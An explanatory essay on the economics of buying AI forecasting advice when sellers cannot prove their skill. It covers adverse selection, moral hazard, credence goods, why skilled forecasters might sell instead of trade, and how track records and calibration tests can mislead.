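# Paying for AI-generated advice when the seller cannot prove its skill

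## Why is advice hard to buy from a seller who cannot prove skill?

People and firms pay for advice such as a broker's stock tip, a lawyer's opinion, a doctor's diagnosis or a consultant's forecast. More and more of it comes from AI advisers. An AI adviser is an AI system, together with the company that runs it, that customers pay for predictions, recommendations or answers. The seller usually knows more than the buyer about how good the advice is. Since the 1960s, economists have studied how this imbalance affects markets, in a field called the economics of information.

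Suppose an AI company offers to forecast, for a yearly fee, which of an importer's shipments will arrive late, and claims 70% accuracy. The importer cannot check this figure because the company chose the questions behind it and does not disclose them. Even if the figure is true, it might mean little. If seven in ten shipments arrive on time anyway, a program that always answers "on time" will be right 70% of the time. A skilled seller (one whose advice improves the buyer's decisions on average) and an unskilled seller (one whose advice does not) could therefore advertise the same accuracy.

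The offer is believable, since *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard forecasting questions. Specialised firms such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen usually build the leading systems, and general-purpose models are about six months behind. But other companies' skill is no evidence that the company that approached the importer has any, and it makes an unfounded claim easier to believe. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes one founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on future events, and another who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them both but grants that the second result could be luck. An importer about to sign a contract would want more evidence than a founder's word. Well-informed commentators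 may also have a stake in the answer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) argues that AI agents are now close to top human level, and de Neufville discloses a working relationship with Preseen.

### How bad advice drives out good

The standard account of markets where buyers cannot judge quality comes from Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information. In Akerlof's example, the owner of a used car has learned over time whether it is good or a "lemon", American slang for a bad car, but a buyer cannot tell. Good cars and lemons therefore sell at the same price, which reflects the quality of the average car. This is more than a lemon is worth but less than a good car is worth, so owners of good cars keep them. The average quality of the cars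 for sale then falls, and the price falls with it. Economists call this process adverse selection.

The market for advice can collapse when buyers cannot tell skilled sellers from unskilled ones. Suppose skilled advice is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 60, including whatever the seller could have earned by using the advice instead of selling it. Unskilled advice is worth nothing and costs nothing. If half the sellers are skilled and a buyer cannot tell which, the advice is worth 50 on average, so the buyer will pay at most 50. At that price a skilled seller loses 10 on every sale and leaves. Only unskilled sellers remain, and once buyers realize this, the price falls to zero. Buyers and skilled sellers together lose the gain of 40 that each skilled sale would have created.

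If a share q of sellers are skilled, buyers pay at most 100q. Skilled sellers stay only if they receive at least 60, so at least 60% of sellers must be skilled. The market can still fail above that threshold. With 70 skilled sellers and 30 unskilled ones, buyers pay up to 70, which leaves a skilled seller a profit of 10 and an unskilled one a profit of 70. That profit attracts more unskilled sellers, and the seventeenth to enter pushes the price below 60, so the skilled sellers leave.

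This can also happen when quality varies continuously. In Akerlof's own model, car quality x is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car is worth more to the buyer. Yet at a price p (up to 2), only owners whose cars are worth p or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which buyers value at only 0.75p, so no car sells at any price.

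Akerlof assumed that buyers reason well, but real buyers may not. In a simulated market described in *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants relied too much on AI systems when bad systems were common. Such a market can fill with poor advice without collapsing, which may leave buyers worse off than if there were no market.

The result also depends on the seller knowing more than the buyer. Akerlof found that trade continues if both sides have the same estimates of each car's quality. Some forecasting companies probably do not know how good they are, since a few lucky months look much like skill even to the company itself. But they do know whether they have paid for the data, computing and staff that good forecasts require. In the worked example, that difference in knowledge is enough to drive out the companies that have paid.

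Most of this problem would disappear if sellers could prove their quality at no cost. The best sellers would do so, and buyers would then think less of those who stayed silent. That would push the next best to come forward, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this unravelling. Erlei and colleagues note that it often stops partway in practice because sellers publicise their favourable results and withhold the others.

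### Hidden quality and hidden action

Even a skilled seller may not make the effort to give good advice. Arrow's *The Economics of Agency* (1984) separated problems of hidden information, typically adverse selection, from problems of hidden action, which economists call moral hazard. The term "moral hazard" comes from insurance, where an owner insured against fire has less reason to prevent one. In a market for advice, it means that the seller can cut effort or costs after the deal without the buyer seeing it. Arrow's main example is a doctor whose patient cannot check how diligent the treatment was.

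Suppose the forecasting company is skilled and wins the importer's contract. Three months later it moves the service to a cheaper AI model but keeps the same name and fee. This model substitution saves it most of the 60, and from then on the importer is in effect dealing with an unskilled seller. A test before signing would have caught a company that never had any skill, but not one that switched models afterwards.

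The importer cannot infer the adviser's effort from the results, because results also depend on luck. A careful forecast fails when port workers strike without warning, and a lazy forecast of "on time" is right on most days. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, traced the problem to the fact that a contract cannot specify an action that nobody can observe. The natural remedy is monitoring. Holmstrom showed, within his model, that any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can improve the contract for both sides. For an AI adviser, that information might be a log of which model answered each request.

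Arrow observed that doctors' fees do not depend at all on outcomes, though linking the two seems the obvious alternative. Malpractice liability holds doctors responsible for outcomes to some extent, but only for serious failures. Arrow thought that much of patients' protection came instead from professional ethics, which doctors learn in training and which reputation and formal punishment reinforce. A company that sells AI forecasts belongs to no licensed profession, so its customers have less of this protection.

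### When a buyer can judge advice

How much this matters depends on when the buyer finds out what the advice was worth. Economists sort goods by that moment, following a classification that Phillip Nelson began in 1970. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give everyday examples. Petrol is an ordinary good, whose qualities everyone already knows. Clothes are search goods, which a buyer can judge by inspecting them before buying. Wine is an experience good, which the buyer has to drink to judge. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Repairs are the usual example, and *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (2014) adds medical and legal advice.

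AI advice falls into several of these classes, depending on what the buyer asks for.

| Advice from an AI system | When the buyer can judge it | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Solution to an equation | Before use, by checking it | A buyer who has checked it already has it |
| Weather forecast | After use, within days | One forecast shows almost nothing |
| Stock tip | After use, but slowly | Luck hides skill for a long time |
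| Legal opinion | Often never | If nobody sues, nothing tests the opinion |
| Diagnosis | Sometimes after use, often never | Many patients recover whatever the treatment |

If an AI system gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, that does not make the forecast wrong, since three in ten such days should be dry. A single forecast is therefore close to a credence good, but a few hundred of them together are an experience good, because the buyer can check whether it rained on about 70% of those days.

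A seller of credence goods can cheat without the customer detecting it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish undertreatment (the customer gets less than the problem needs), overtreatment (the customer gets more than it needs) and overcharging (the customer is billed for something more expensive than they received). All three can happen with AI advice. A legal AI system might skim a contract that needed close reading or write a forty-page analysis where a paragraph would do, and its seller might bill for the large model after running the small one. The problem seems to be real in repair and medicine. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. This gap is what we would expect if informed patients are harder to overtreat,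 though doctors may just like surgery less than other people do.

Economists disagree about whether competition prevents fraud by experts. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model it does, provided that customers are alike, that it makes sense for the same expert to diagnose and fix the problem, and that customers can either verify what they received or hold the expert liable for doing too little. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, model customers who differ in patience and in how hard they find it to shop around, and they find no equilibrium without fraud. Real customers do differ in these ways, which favours Chiu and Karni's result. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also deliberately leave out hidden differences in experts' ability and shirking on the diagnosis, both of which a buyer of AI advice has to worry about.

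### The disclosure paradox

Inspecting before paying, an ordinary precaution with goods, works badly for information. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described what economists now call the disclosure paradox. A buyer has to see information to know what it is worth, but then no longer needs to pay for it. If the forecasting company names the ship that will be late to show how useful its tip is, the importer can reroute the order and decline the contract.

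Partial remedies exist, such as legal rights over the use of the information. Arrow suggested that without full protection, the buyer might judge the information by the average past value of similar information. This leads to the problem Akerlof described, in which good sellers leave because buyers pay for average quality.

A good record would partly solve this problem, because a company can demonstrate its skill on old questions without giving away tomorrow's forecast. But the importer would still have to hear the tip to learn whether it was new, since its own agent in the port may already have reported the late ship.

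### What is particular to AI advisers

Some of these difficulties apply to information of any kind. *Information Markets and Nonmarkets* (Bergemann and Ottaviani, 2021) lists three: information is hard to evaluate, costs almost nothing to duplicate, and is hard to keep from people who have not paid. The difficulties differ in a few ways when the adviser is an AI.

Software can serve extra customers at little extra cost, which helps both skilled and unskilled sellers. Suppose a forecasting system costs 6,000 to build and nothing to run. With 100 customers the cost is 60 each, so at a price of 50 the company never recovers its money. With 200 customers the cost is 30 each, and the company can stay in a market that a human consultant with a cost of 60 per client would have to leave. Scale can therefore soften adverse selection. But an unskilled seller can also serve any number of customers,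 and it can start immediately. As Alexander explains, an AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose model inside a program that guides it through a long process of research. From outside, a buyer would struggle to tell a good program from a few lines of instructions and a new brand name. Once a company has built its system, it may go on selling at almost any price, so the damage comes earlier, when a company that expects a low price decides not to build. Bergemann and Ottaviani call this a hold-up problem.

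The link between an AI adviser's name and the system behind it is also unusually weak. A human forecaster keeps the same name and much the same brain for a whole career. An AI company can retire a service with a bad record and relaunch it under another name within days. It can also keep a respected name and replace the system overnight, so that last year's record describes a system no longer in use.

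Finally, the same system serves many buyers at once. If it misjudges a port, its error affects every importer it advises, and a stock tip loses value as more customers trade on it. One advantage is that customers can pool their results to test the system's skill. An importer with 50 shipments a year would need a long time to tell skill from luck, but a hundred such importers would together have 5,000 cases within a year.

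Akerlof named several institutions that counter doubts about quality. Guarantees move the risk to the seller, brand names let disappointed customers retaliate, and licences certify a level of competence. The remedies for AI advice are similar. A seller can publish a record of past forecasts, or agree to a scoring formula under which it earns most by stating its honest probabilities. It can take its fee only when the results are good, or put up a bond that it forfeits if the advice proves bad. The buyer can ask to inspect some of the advice before paying, or have an auditor check which model is running. All of these remedies depend on something that the buyer, or someone the buyer trusts, can observe. The importer will know within weeks which shipments came late, so it is much better placed to use them than a client who has bought a legal opinion.

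## Why would a skilled forecaster sell predictions instead of using them?

Part of a skilled seller's cost of giving advice is the money it could have made by using the advice itself. That part is close to zero for advice about which of an importer's shipments will be late, but it may be nearly the whole cost of giving a stock tip. Someone who knows which shares will rise can buy them, so an offer to name them for $49 a month looks odd. A reader of the blog Overcoming Bias raised the same doubt about prediction markets such as Kalshi, asking why competent predictors would ever honestly declare their predictions if there is an active market.

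Stansberry Research's *How to Beat the Market With the Power of AI* advertises a trading system from the software company TradeSmith, with an average return of 374% a year over five years in back tests, which are trials on past data. At that rate, $10,000 would grow to about $24 million in five years. A company that trusted the figure would have little need to sell subscriptions. Another Stansberry advertisement, *The AI Predicting Storms Is Now Giving Investors an Edge*, itself points out that funds like Medallion keep their edge to themselves. Medallion's manager, Renaissance Technologies, runs the fund almost entirely for its own staff.

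Suppose that of 1,000 people who say they can beat the stock market, 100 can. Most of those 100 would rather trade, so only 20 sell tips. Of the other 900, 720 sell tips, since they have no other way to profit from their claim. Only 20 of the 740 tip sellers are skilled, so learning that someone sells tips lowers the chance that they are skilled from 10% to under 3%.

The drop is this large because unskilled people in the example are four times as likely to sell as skilled people. If skilled people had nothing better to do with their forecasts, they would sell as often as unskilled people, and the chance that a seller is skilled would stay at 10%. A buyer therefore needs to know what a skilled forecaster could have done instead of selling, which varies a great deal between kinds of advice.

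### Too little money, and too much risk

Some skilled forecasters have little money to bet with. Take one who is right 55% of the time on even-money bets, where a winner gains as much as they staked and a loser forfeits the stake. Small stakes waste the skill, while large ones let a run of losses wipe out the gains. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out which stake makes capital grow fastest in the long run. For even-money bets it is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, here 55% − 45% = 10% of capital. A win then multiplies the capital by 1.1 and a loss multiplies it by 0.9, so the growth rate per bet is

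0.55 × ln(1.1) + 0.45 × ln(0.9) ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5%.

At a growth rate of about 0.5% per bet, a forecaster with $10,000 gains about $50 per bet, while a buyer with $10 million who follows the same forecasts gains about $50,000. (These figures are half the average gain because losses slow compounding.) If the buyer pays the forecaster a tenth of the $50,000, the forecaster receives $5,000, a hundred times what the forecast would have earned on the forecaster's own money.

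Lack of capital is a reasonable excuse for a newcomer to sell predictions, but less so for someone who has sold winning tips for a decade. If a bankroll grows 0.5% per bet, $10,000 becomes $10 million in about 1,400 bets, which takes a little over five years at five bets a week. Investors could supply the capital sooner, but they have as much trouble as any other buyer in telling skill from luck.

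Bets are also risky. After 138 of them the forecaster's capital has typically doubled, but there is still more than a one-in-four chance that it has shrunk. Someone with rent to pay may well prefer a fee. But caution cannot fully explain a seller who never bets. Even a very cautious person gains from a small enough bet when the odds are favourable and trading costs are lower than the expected profit, so a risk-averse seller should still trade a little.

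### When the market is too small

Markets often cannot absorb a large bet at a good price. FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* simulated what the company could have bought on Kalshi in February 2026 with $100,000. Its AI system made forecasts for 153 markets and found 24 bets worth placing. Kalshi had enough offers at acceptable prices to fill only 8 completely, and about half of the money stayed unused. The AI and the market disagreed most about whether SpaceX would make more than 12 launches that month. The AI gave this a 45% chance and the market 6%, but the simulated portfolio could put just $60 into the bet. A buyer with $10 million, who would stake $1 million at a time under the Kelly rule, could do very little on such an exchange.

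A forecaster can also run out of profitable trades. The founder who turned $35 into about $2 million on Kalshi told Alexander that he could not do it again, because his AI had already taken the easy profits and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (Agarwal, 2026) identifies him as Theo Summer of Preseen and reports that the company is running pilots with some of the world's largest hedge funds. Agarwal's firm led Preseen's seed round, so Agarwal has a stake in its success. Trading first and selling later is what one would expect of a skilled forecaster who had run out of profitable trades. It does not settle why Preseen sells to funds instead of starting one, though a fund needs outside capital and regulatory approval, and Preseen had only its two founders.

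Skill at predicting rare events earns especially little from trading. *Failing to forecast rare events* (Dow and Bond, 2020) models traders who choose between betting on common events and on rare ones, with a limit on the size of their positions. Dealers know that some customers are well informed, so they keep the price of a bet on an event well above zero, however rare the event is. This prevents traders from buying an enormous position with a small sum. Betting against a rare event earns almost nothing, because everyone knows it is unlikely to happen. In the model, the most skilled traders therefore specialise in common events, the less skilled in rare ones, and the least skilled do not trade.

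A reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers, can gain far more from an accurate forecast than the forecaster, who could make little by trading on it. Suppose the reinsurer has sold $100 million of cover against a war and estimates the yearly risk at 1%. If the true risk is 3%, an accurate forecast would show that it should expect $3 million of claims a year instead of the $1 million it has allowed for.

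Even in a busy market, a forecaster can know more than the price reflects and still be unable to profit by trading. Suppose traders can buy a bet for 52 cents or sell it for 48, and it pays $1 if an event happens. If a forecaster correctly puts the chance at 51%, buying loses one cent on average and selling loses three. In a discussion of work by David Johnstone, Overcoming Bias gives this gap between the two prices, called the bid-ask spread, as a reason to rate forecasters on the accuracy of their probabilities instead of their trading profits. A forecaster whose estimate falls inside the spread can be more accurate than others but can't earn more by trading.

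### When there is nothing to bet on

Much of the advice that people buy is about outcomes that nobody can trade on. For example, no exchange takes bets on whether one importer's containers will reach Rotterdam by Friday. That forecast is valuable because the importer can use it to make decisions, and a forecaster without a business to run cannot capture that value by trading.

Suppose 30 in 100 shipments arrive late, each late arrival costs the importer $10,000 in lost sales, and a backup order that prevents the loss costs $4,000. Without a forecast, the importer does best to order no backups, because ordering one every time would cost $4,000 per shipment, while doing nothing loses an average of $3,000. Suppose a forecaster then flags 30 of the 100 shipments, and 21 of those would have been late. The 30 backup orders cost $120,000, and the nine missed late shipments cost $90,000. The importer's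 total cost falls from $300,000 to $210,000, so the advice is worth $900 per shipment.

Bergemann and Ottaviani define the value of information as the buyer's expected payoff from acting on it minus the expected payoff without it. The same forecast can therefore be worth different amounts to different buyers. If backup orders cost $8,000 each, the importer would ignore the flags, because only 70% of flagged shipments are late and each order would avoid an average loss of $7,000.

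Markets also handle conditional questions badly, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash. As Alexander explains, a prediction market on such a question has to refund every bet if the condition never comes true, and it draws fewer customers than sports betting. An exchange also cannot settle a bet on what would have happened otherwise, since nobody observes it. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all offer conditional forecasts. The lack of a market gives them a good reason to sell these forecasts, but their skill at them is also less certain. About a year before Alexander wrote, in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts still thought the systems trailed the best human forecasters.

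### What selling does to a market tip

In a market, selling a tip also reduces its value, because customers who act on it push up the share's price. People who have not paid for the tip can learn something from the price too.

In the standard model of trading on private information, which Albert Kyle published in 1985, combined profit falls as more traders act on the same signal. If n traders who do not mind risk all receive the signal and compete, their combined profit is proportional to √n/(n + 1). Two traders together earn about 94% of what one would earn alone, ten earn 57%, and a hundred earn 20%. A forecaster with plenty of capital and no aversion to risk would therefore earn the most by telling nobody.

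Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer's *A Monopolistic Market for Information* (1986) showed that a seller may earn more by adding noise to the signal, and even by adding a different random error for each customer. Customers with a noisier signal trade more cautiously, so prices reveal less of the information. In their *Selling and Trading on Information in Financial Markets* (1988), the owner of the information can trade on it as well as sell it. Selling can be worthwhile when traders are risk-averse, because several of them together will bet more than one would alone.

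Diego García and Francesco Sangiorgi later found, in *Information Sales and Strategic Trading* (2011), that a seller facing such cautious traders should sell either a signal that is as precise as possible to a single client or very imprecise information to as many clients as possible. The second option is better when spreading the risk matters more than the competition between buyers. A cheap newsletter with thousands of readers fits this description, so its vague tips do not prove that the publisher knows nothing, though this does little to reassure subscribers.

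The seller can also keep the signal private and sell a share of the profits from trading on it. *Direct and Indirect Sale of Information* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1990) compares a direct sale, in which buyers see the signal and trade on it, with an indirect sale, in which they buy shares in a fund that the seller manages. Buyers who trade on the signal ignore how their trades reduce other buyers' profits, while a fund manager can take this into account and trade less. But a fund that charges one price per share cannot collect everything its investors would be willing to pay, whereas a direct seller can charge a fee equal to the signal's full value to the buyer.

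If all traders are alike and the fund's price per share is fixed, selling the signal directly earns more when market prices reveal little of it, and selling shares in a fund earns more when they reveal a lot. A fund that can use other pricing schemes, such as an entry fee on top of the share price, always earns more in this model. The results may change when traders have their own information and there are several risky assets. Still, the model gives a buyer of tips on heavily traded shares good reason to ask why the seller does not run a fund.

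### What investment newsletters have been worth

Investment newsletters are a good test of the suspicion that people who sell forecasts lack skill, because their publishers could trade on their own advice in large, open markets. In *Market Timing Ability and Volatility Implied in Investment Newsletters' Asset Allocation Recommendations*, John Graham and Campbell Harvey (1996) studied 237 newsletters that advised readers between 1980 and 1992 on how to divide their money between shares and cash. Only a small number appeared to earn more than a fixed mix of shares and cash with equally variable returns.

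In *Performance Evaluation with Transactions Data* (1999), Andrew Metrick found no significant evidence of stock-picking skill across 153 investment newsletters. Newsletters that had recently done well did not go on to outperform the others in the short run, so readers could not have gained by following recent winners.

A more recent study found more skill among sellers, but little sign that buyers can recognise it. In *Finfluencers*, Ali Kakhbod and colleagues (2023) analysed people who give investment tips on a social media platform and classed 28% as skilled, with tips that beat the market by 2.6% a month after adjusting for risk. Another 16% had no skill, and the tips of the remaining 56% did 2.3% a month worse than the market. This last group had more followers than the skilled one. Some people who could profit from trading evidently do share what they know, perhaps because an audience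 is valuable too. But a follower who picked a tipster at random would more often than not have underperformed the market, and one who chose by popularity would have done even worse.

### What changes when the forecaster is an AI

A human forecaster who spends a week on a client's question cannot spend that week trading, but an AI system can do both at once. Alexander paid $8 for a forecast that took five minutes, while a team of human superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts, would cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. Because each extra answer costs an AI company so little, it does not have to choose between selling forecasts and trading on them, unless its customers would trade on the same answers.

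Forecasts for shipments and other private decisions are worth selling as widely as possible because they are cheap to copy and one importer's forecast usually loses no value when another importer buys one. Cheap copying is much less useful for stock tips. Serving a hundred customers may cost almost nothing, but by the formula above, they would together make a fifth of what one customer could make alone. An AI company with a real edge in the stock market should therefore keep it in-house, put it into a fund, or sell it to very few clients. The low cost of serving each customer does not explain why such a company would offer its edge to the public for a small monthly fee.

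In The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Dan Schwarz, who runs FutureSearch, is asked why a company with a superforecaster would not just play the markets. He replies that most trading profits do not come from better forecasts. The AIs that make money on the prediction market Polymarket mostly quote prices to other traders, exploit price differences or react quickly to news. He adds that it is not clear whether superforecasters can beat the financial markets, or how. Schwarz sells forecasts, so he has an interest in giving this answer, but it fits the weak results of newsletters. He also doubts that outsiders would ever hear about a hedge fund that had profited from forecasting. If he is right, AI forecasters are sold to the public partly because nobody found it more profitable to keep them secret.

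FutureSearch does trade, though Schwarz says its profits fluctuate too much to prove anything yet. It treats prediction markets as a test, and if its forecasts beat the crowd's, it hopes to apply the method to questions that have no market price, which is a coherent reason to sell. The forecasts can also be useful before they beat the market. Flahavan, in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, reports that one AI was less accurate than the consensus on busy prediction markets, but that combining its forecasts with the market price was more accurate than using the price alone.

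The company's work on shares is harder to explain. FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* reports that a portfolio with no real money in it beat the S&P 500 between August 2025 and May 2026, with an annualized return 21% above what its risk would justify. The analysis behind it cost at least $10,000. At that rate of return, a real portfolio of about $50,000 would have covered the cost within a year, before trading expenses, so lack of capital is a poor explanation for selling the forecasts. FutureSearch has since stopped actively updating the tool. A company confident of a 21% edge would more likely have raised money to trade on it.

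Investors have put money into companies that sell forecasts. Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) reports that Mantic raised $4 million in its first funding round from backers that included DRW, a firm best known for trading. A trading firm may make such an investment because it expects selling forecasts to be a better business than betting on them, or because it wants a cheap way to follow a technology that it would like to use itself.

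### What a buyer can infer from an offer

The suspicion is strongest for tips on large markets and has almost no force for advice that only the buyer can use.

| Advice | What a skilled seller could do instead | What the offer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Tips on heavily traded shares | Trade or run a fund | Strong evidence against skill if the seller does not trade |
| Odds on small prediction markets | Trade, up to a low limit | Weak evidence against skill; an established seller should have past profits to show |
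| The risk of a war or a default | Trade, usually for little profit | Little either way |
| The likely effects of a decision | Usually nothing | Almost nothing either way |
| Forecasts of the buyer's own shipments | Nothing | Nothing either way |

In the last two rows, the decision to sell forecasts is no longer a reason to distrust the seller, but it isn't evidence of skill either. If one in ten companies that offer shipping forecasts is skilled, the importer still has a one in ten chance of choosing a skilled one.

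A buyer of market tips can ask whether the seller bets its own money on them, but a yes does not prove skill. A seller whose readers trust it can profit by buying shares shortly before recommending them, then selling after the recommendation pushes up the price. Capital Gains Research Bureau, an investment adviser whose case the US Supreme Court decided in 1963, did this with a newsletter that had about 5,000 subscribers. It is more reassuring if the seller commits to holding its positions for as long as it advises its customers to hold theirs.

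## How much does a track record prove?

A company's decision to sell shipping forecasts says nothing about its skill, so the importer will want to see past results. How many it needs depends mainly on how large an edge the seller claims. Suppose a seller answers yes-or-no questions on which both answers are equally likely, and claims to be right 60% of the time. A coin-flipper would be right 50% of the time. The buyer wants a test that a coin-flipper has only a 5% chance of passing and that a seller with the claimed accuracy has an 80% chance of passing. The number of independent questions this takes is roughly

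n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the accuracy of an unskilled seller and p₁ is the accuracy claimed. The two constants come from the normal distribution, or bell curve: 1.645 keeps false positives at 5%, and 0.842 gives the 80% chance of recognising real skill, which statisticians call the test's power.

A seller who is right 60% of the time needs about 153 questions and passes with about 87 right answers. One who is right 55% of the time needs about 616, because halving the edge over 50% roughly quadruples the number of questions. At five questions a week, that seller would need more than two years to convince a buyer. A seller who is right 70% of the time needs about 37 questions.

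Few real questions have even odds. Always answering "on time" would be right for 70% of the importer's shipments, so a skilled forecaster has to do better than that. If a forecaster is right 75% of the time, it takes about 500 shipments to show that it beats 70%, which is ten years of business for an importer with 50 shipments a year. A hundred such importers could pool that many results in five weeks. A forecaster that is right about 82% of the time would need only about 81 shipments.

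The questions also have to be independent. If one strike delays forty containers, forecasting those delays is one test of skill, not forty. If questions come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of r, the buyer needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many questions. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the buyer needs 428 questions instead of 153. Counting right answers also treats every mistake as equally serious, so it overstates the skill of an investment manager whose steady gains hide a small chance of ruin.

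### Picking the winner afterwards

These numbers apply only to a forecaster whom the buyer picked before seeing any results. If 1,000 AI models each answer ten yes-or-no questions at random, about one will get all ten right (the chance is 1 in 1,024), and about eleven will get at least nine right. A seller can then show buyers only the perfect model's record, without falsifying any forecasts.

A firm that wanted a thousand human candidates would have to find a thousand people, but an AI company can make new candidates by rewording the instructions, changing the underlying model, or running the same program again, since its answers often vary from run to run. If a short answer costs one cent, 1,000 candidates can answer ten questions for $100. The company may mislead buyers without meaning to, because developers try many versions and keep the one with the best score, which is partly luck.

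A seller can also send different forecasts to different people. It tells half of 1,024 prospective customers that a share will rise and the other half that it will fall, then repeats the process with the half that received the correct forecast. After ten rounds, one customer has received ten correct forecasts in a row, all in advance. This is an old swindle, but AI can now write each target a personal analysis to go with the forecast.

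The usual defence is for sellers to register their forecasts in advance with someone who publishes all of them. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does something like this for political questions. It lists probabilities from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch beside those of experts and of the forecasting platform Metaculus, and tracks how the questions resolve. The forecasts have different dates, so some forecasters may have seen more news than others. A public list stops a company from rewriting its forecasts or dropping the bad ones, but the company could still enter under fifty names. The organiser therefore also has to link every entry to its owner and count all of each owner's entries.

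A buyer who knows the number of entries can raise the pass mark. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted rate of false positives by the number of entries. With 1,000 entries, each may have only a 0.005% chance of passing by luck, so ten right answers out of ten are not enough, but fifteen out of fifteen are. Recognising a seller with 60% accuracy then takes about 556 questions instead of 153, and only about 950 even with a million entries.

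The correction is therefore practical, but it depends on the seller disclosing how many versions it tried. A buyer who cannot find out the number can ignore the old record and test the winning version on new questions, because a coin-flipper with a perfect score is no more likely than any other coin-flipper to get the next ten right.

*I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) describes a test with some of these safeguards. The startup, Samaya, had told Roberts, a Fortune editor, that it could predict companies' quarterly results better than Wall Street analysts. Roberts had it forecast the revenue or earnings per share of 50 companies, each at least a day before the company reported. Samaya came closer than the analysts' consensus on 40 of them. For example, it forecast Palantir's revenue at $2.30 billion, while the analysts expected $2.18 billion and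 the actual figure was $2.31 billion.

A coin-flipper would win 40 or more of 50 comparisons about once in 84,000 attempts, so pure chance is a poor explanation, even if dozens of startups had approached journalists with the same offer. But beating chance doesn't show much skill here, because large companies usually beat the consensus on earnings. A program that just added a little to every consensus estimate would also be more accurate than the consensus most of the time. If it won 75% of comparisons, it would win 40 or more out of 50 about one time in four.

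Samaya seems to have done more than follow the add-a-little rule. It correctly forecast that Verizon's revenue would fall short of the consensus, and Roberts found that most of its wins were by a considerable margin. But all the results came from one earnings season, when a single surprise in the economy could have moved many companies in the same direction. Samaya also helped choose the companies. A second season that tested the add-a-little rule alongside the other forecasts would be much better evidence.

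### Calibration without knowledge

Buyers of probability forecasts often check calibration, meaning whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. This check catches careless forecasters, but someone who knows very little can still pass it. If 30% of shipments arrive late, a forecaster who says "30%" for every shipment is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the buyer decide which shipments need a backup.

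That forecaster at least has to know the average. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that even a forecaster who knows nothing can achieve calibration in the long run by choosing forecasts partly at random. The method works on any sequence of events, even if an opponent who knows the method picks the outcomes to make the forecaster fail, provided that the opponent cannot see each random choice beforehand.

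Foster later published a simpler proof, and a small example shows its main idea. Suppose a rain forecaster can say 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and keeps a tally for each forecast. The tally is the number of rainy days that followed that forecast, minus the number the forecast implied. The tally for 0% can never be negative, and the tally for 100% can never be positive. So either some forecast has a tally of zero, which makes it safe to use, or there are two neighbouring forecasts where the lower one has had too much rain and the higher one too little.

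Suppose it has rained on four more of the "30%" days than forecast, and on four fewer of the "40%" days. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose between the two numbers for the next day. If it rains, either the error at 30% grows by 0.7 or the error at 40% shrinks by 0.6, depending on the coin. If it stays dry, either the error at 30% shrinks by 0.3 or the error at 40% grows by 0.4. Either way, the total error grows by only 0.05 on average. (When the two errors differ in size, the forecaster favours the number with the smaller one.) Steps of one percentage point would cut the growth to 0.005 per day, so the forecaster can get as close to perfect calibration as it likes by using a fine enough scale.

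A real seller with a few hundred forecasts might not get that far. But the result means that calibration alone does not prove knowledge, however long the record. Later papers extended the result to many other tests. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, by Olszewski and Peski, sums up this literature as showing that if an expert who honestly reports the true probabilities can pass an empirical test, an ignorant expert who forecasts strategically can pass it too. In some models, contracts meant to attract only informed experts fail for the same reason. These results apply when a buyer tests one forecaster in isolation and assumes nothing about how events come about.

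### Comparing forecasters on the same questions

A second forecaster makes the trick much harder. Suppose one forecaster gives every shipment a 30% chance of being late. A rival gives half of them 60% and the other half 0%, and the shipments turn out to be late at those rates. Both forecasters are calibrated. But if the buyer sorts the shipments by the rival's forecasts, the first forecaster is no longer calibrated within each group, because 60% of one group and none of the other arrive late.

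Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a formal test called cross-calibration in *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008). For each combination of forecasts the group makes, the test checks whether every forecaster is calibrated in those cases. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes whatever the others do, while an ignorant one fails on all but a small set of possible processes, where "small" has a technical meaning.

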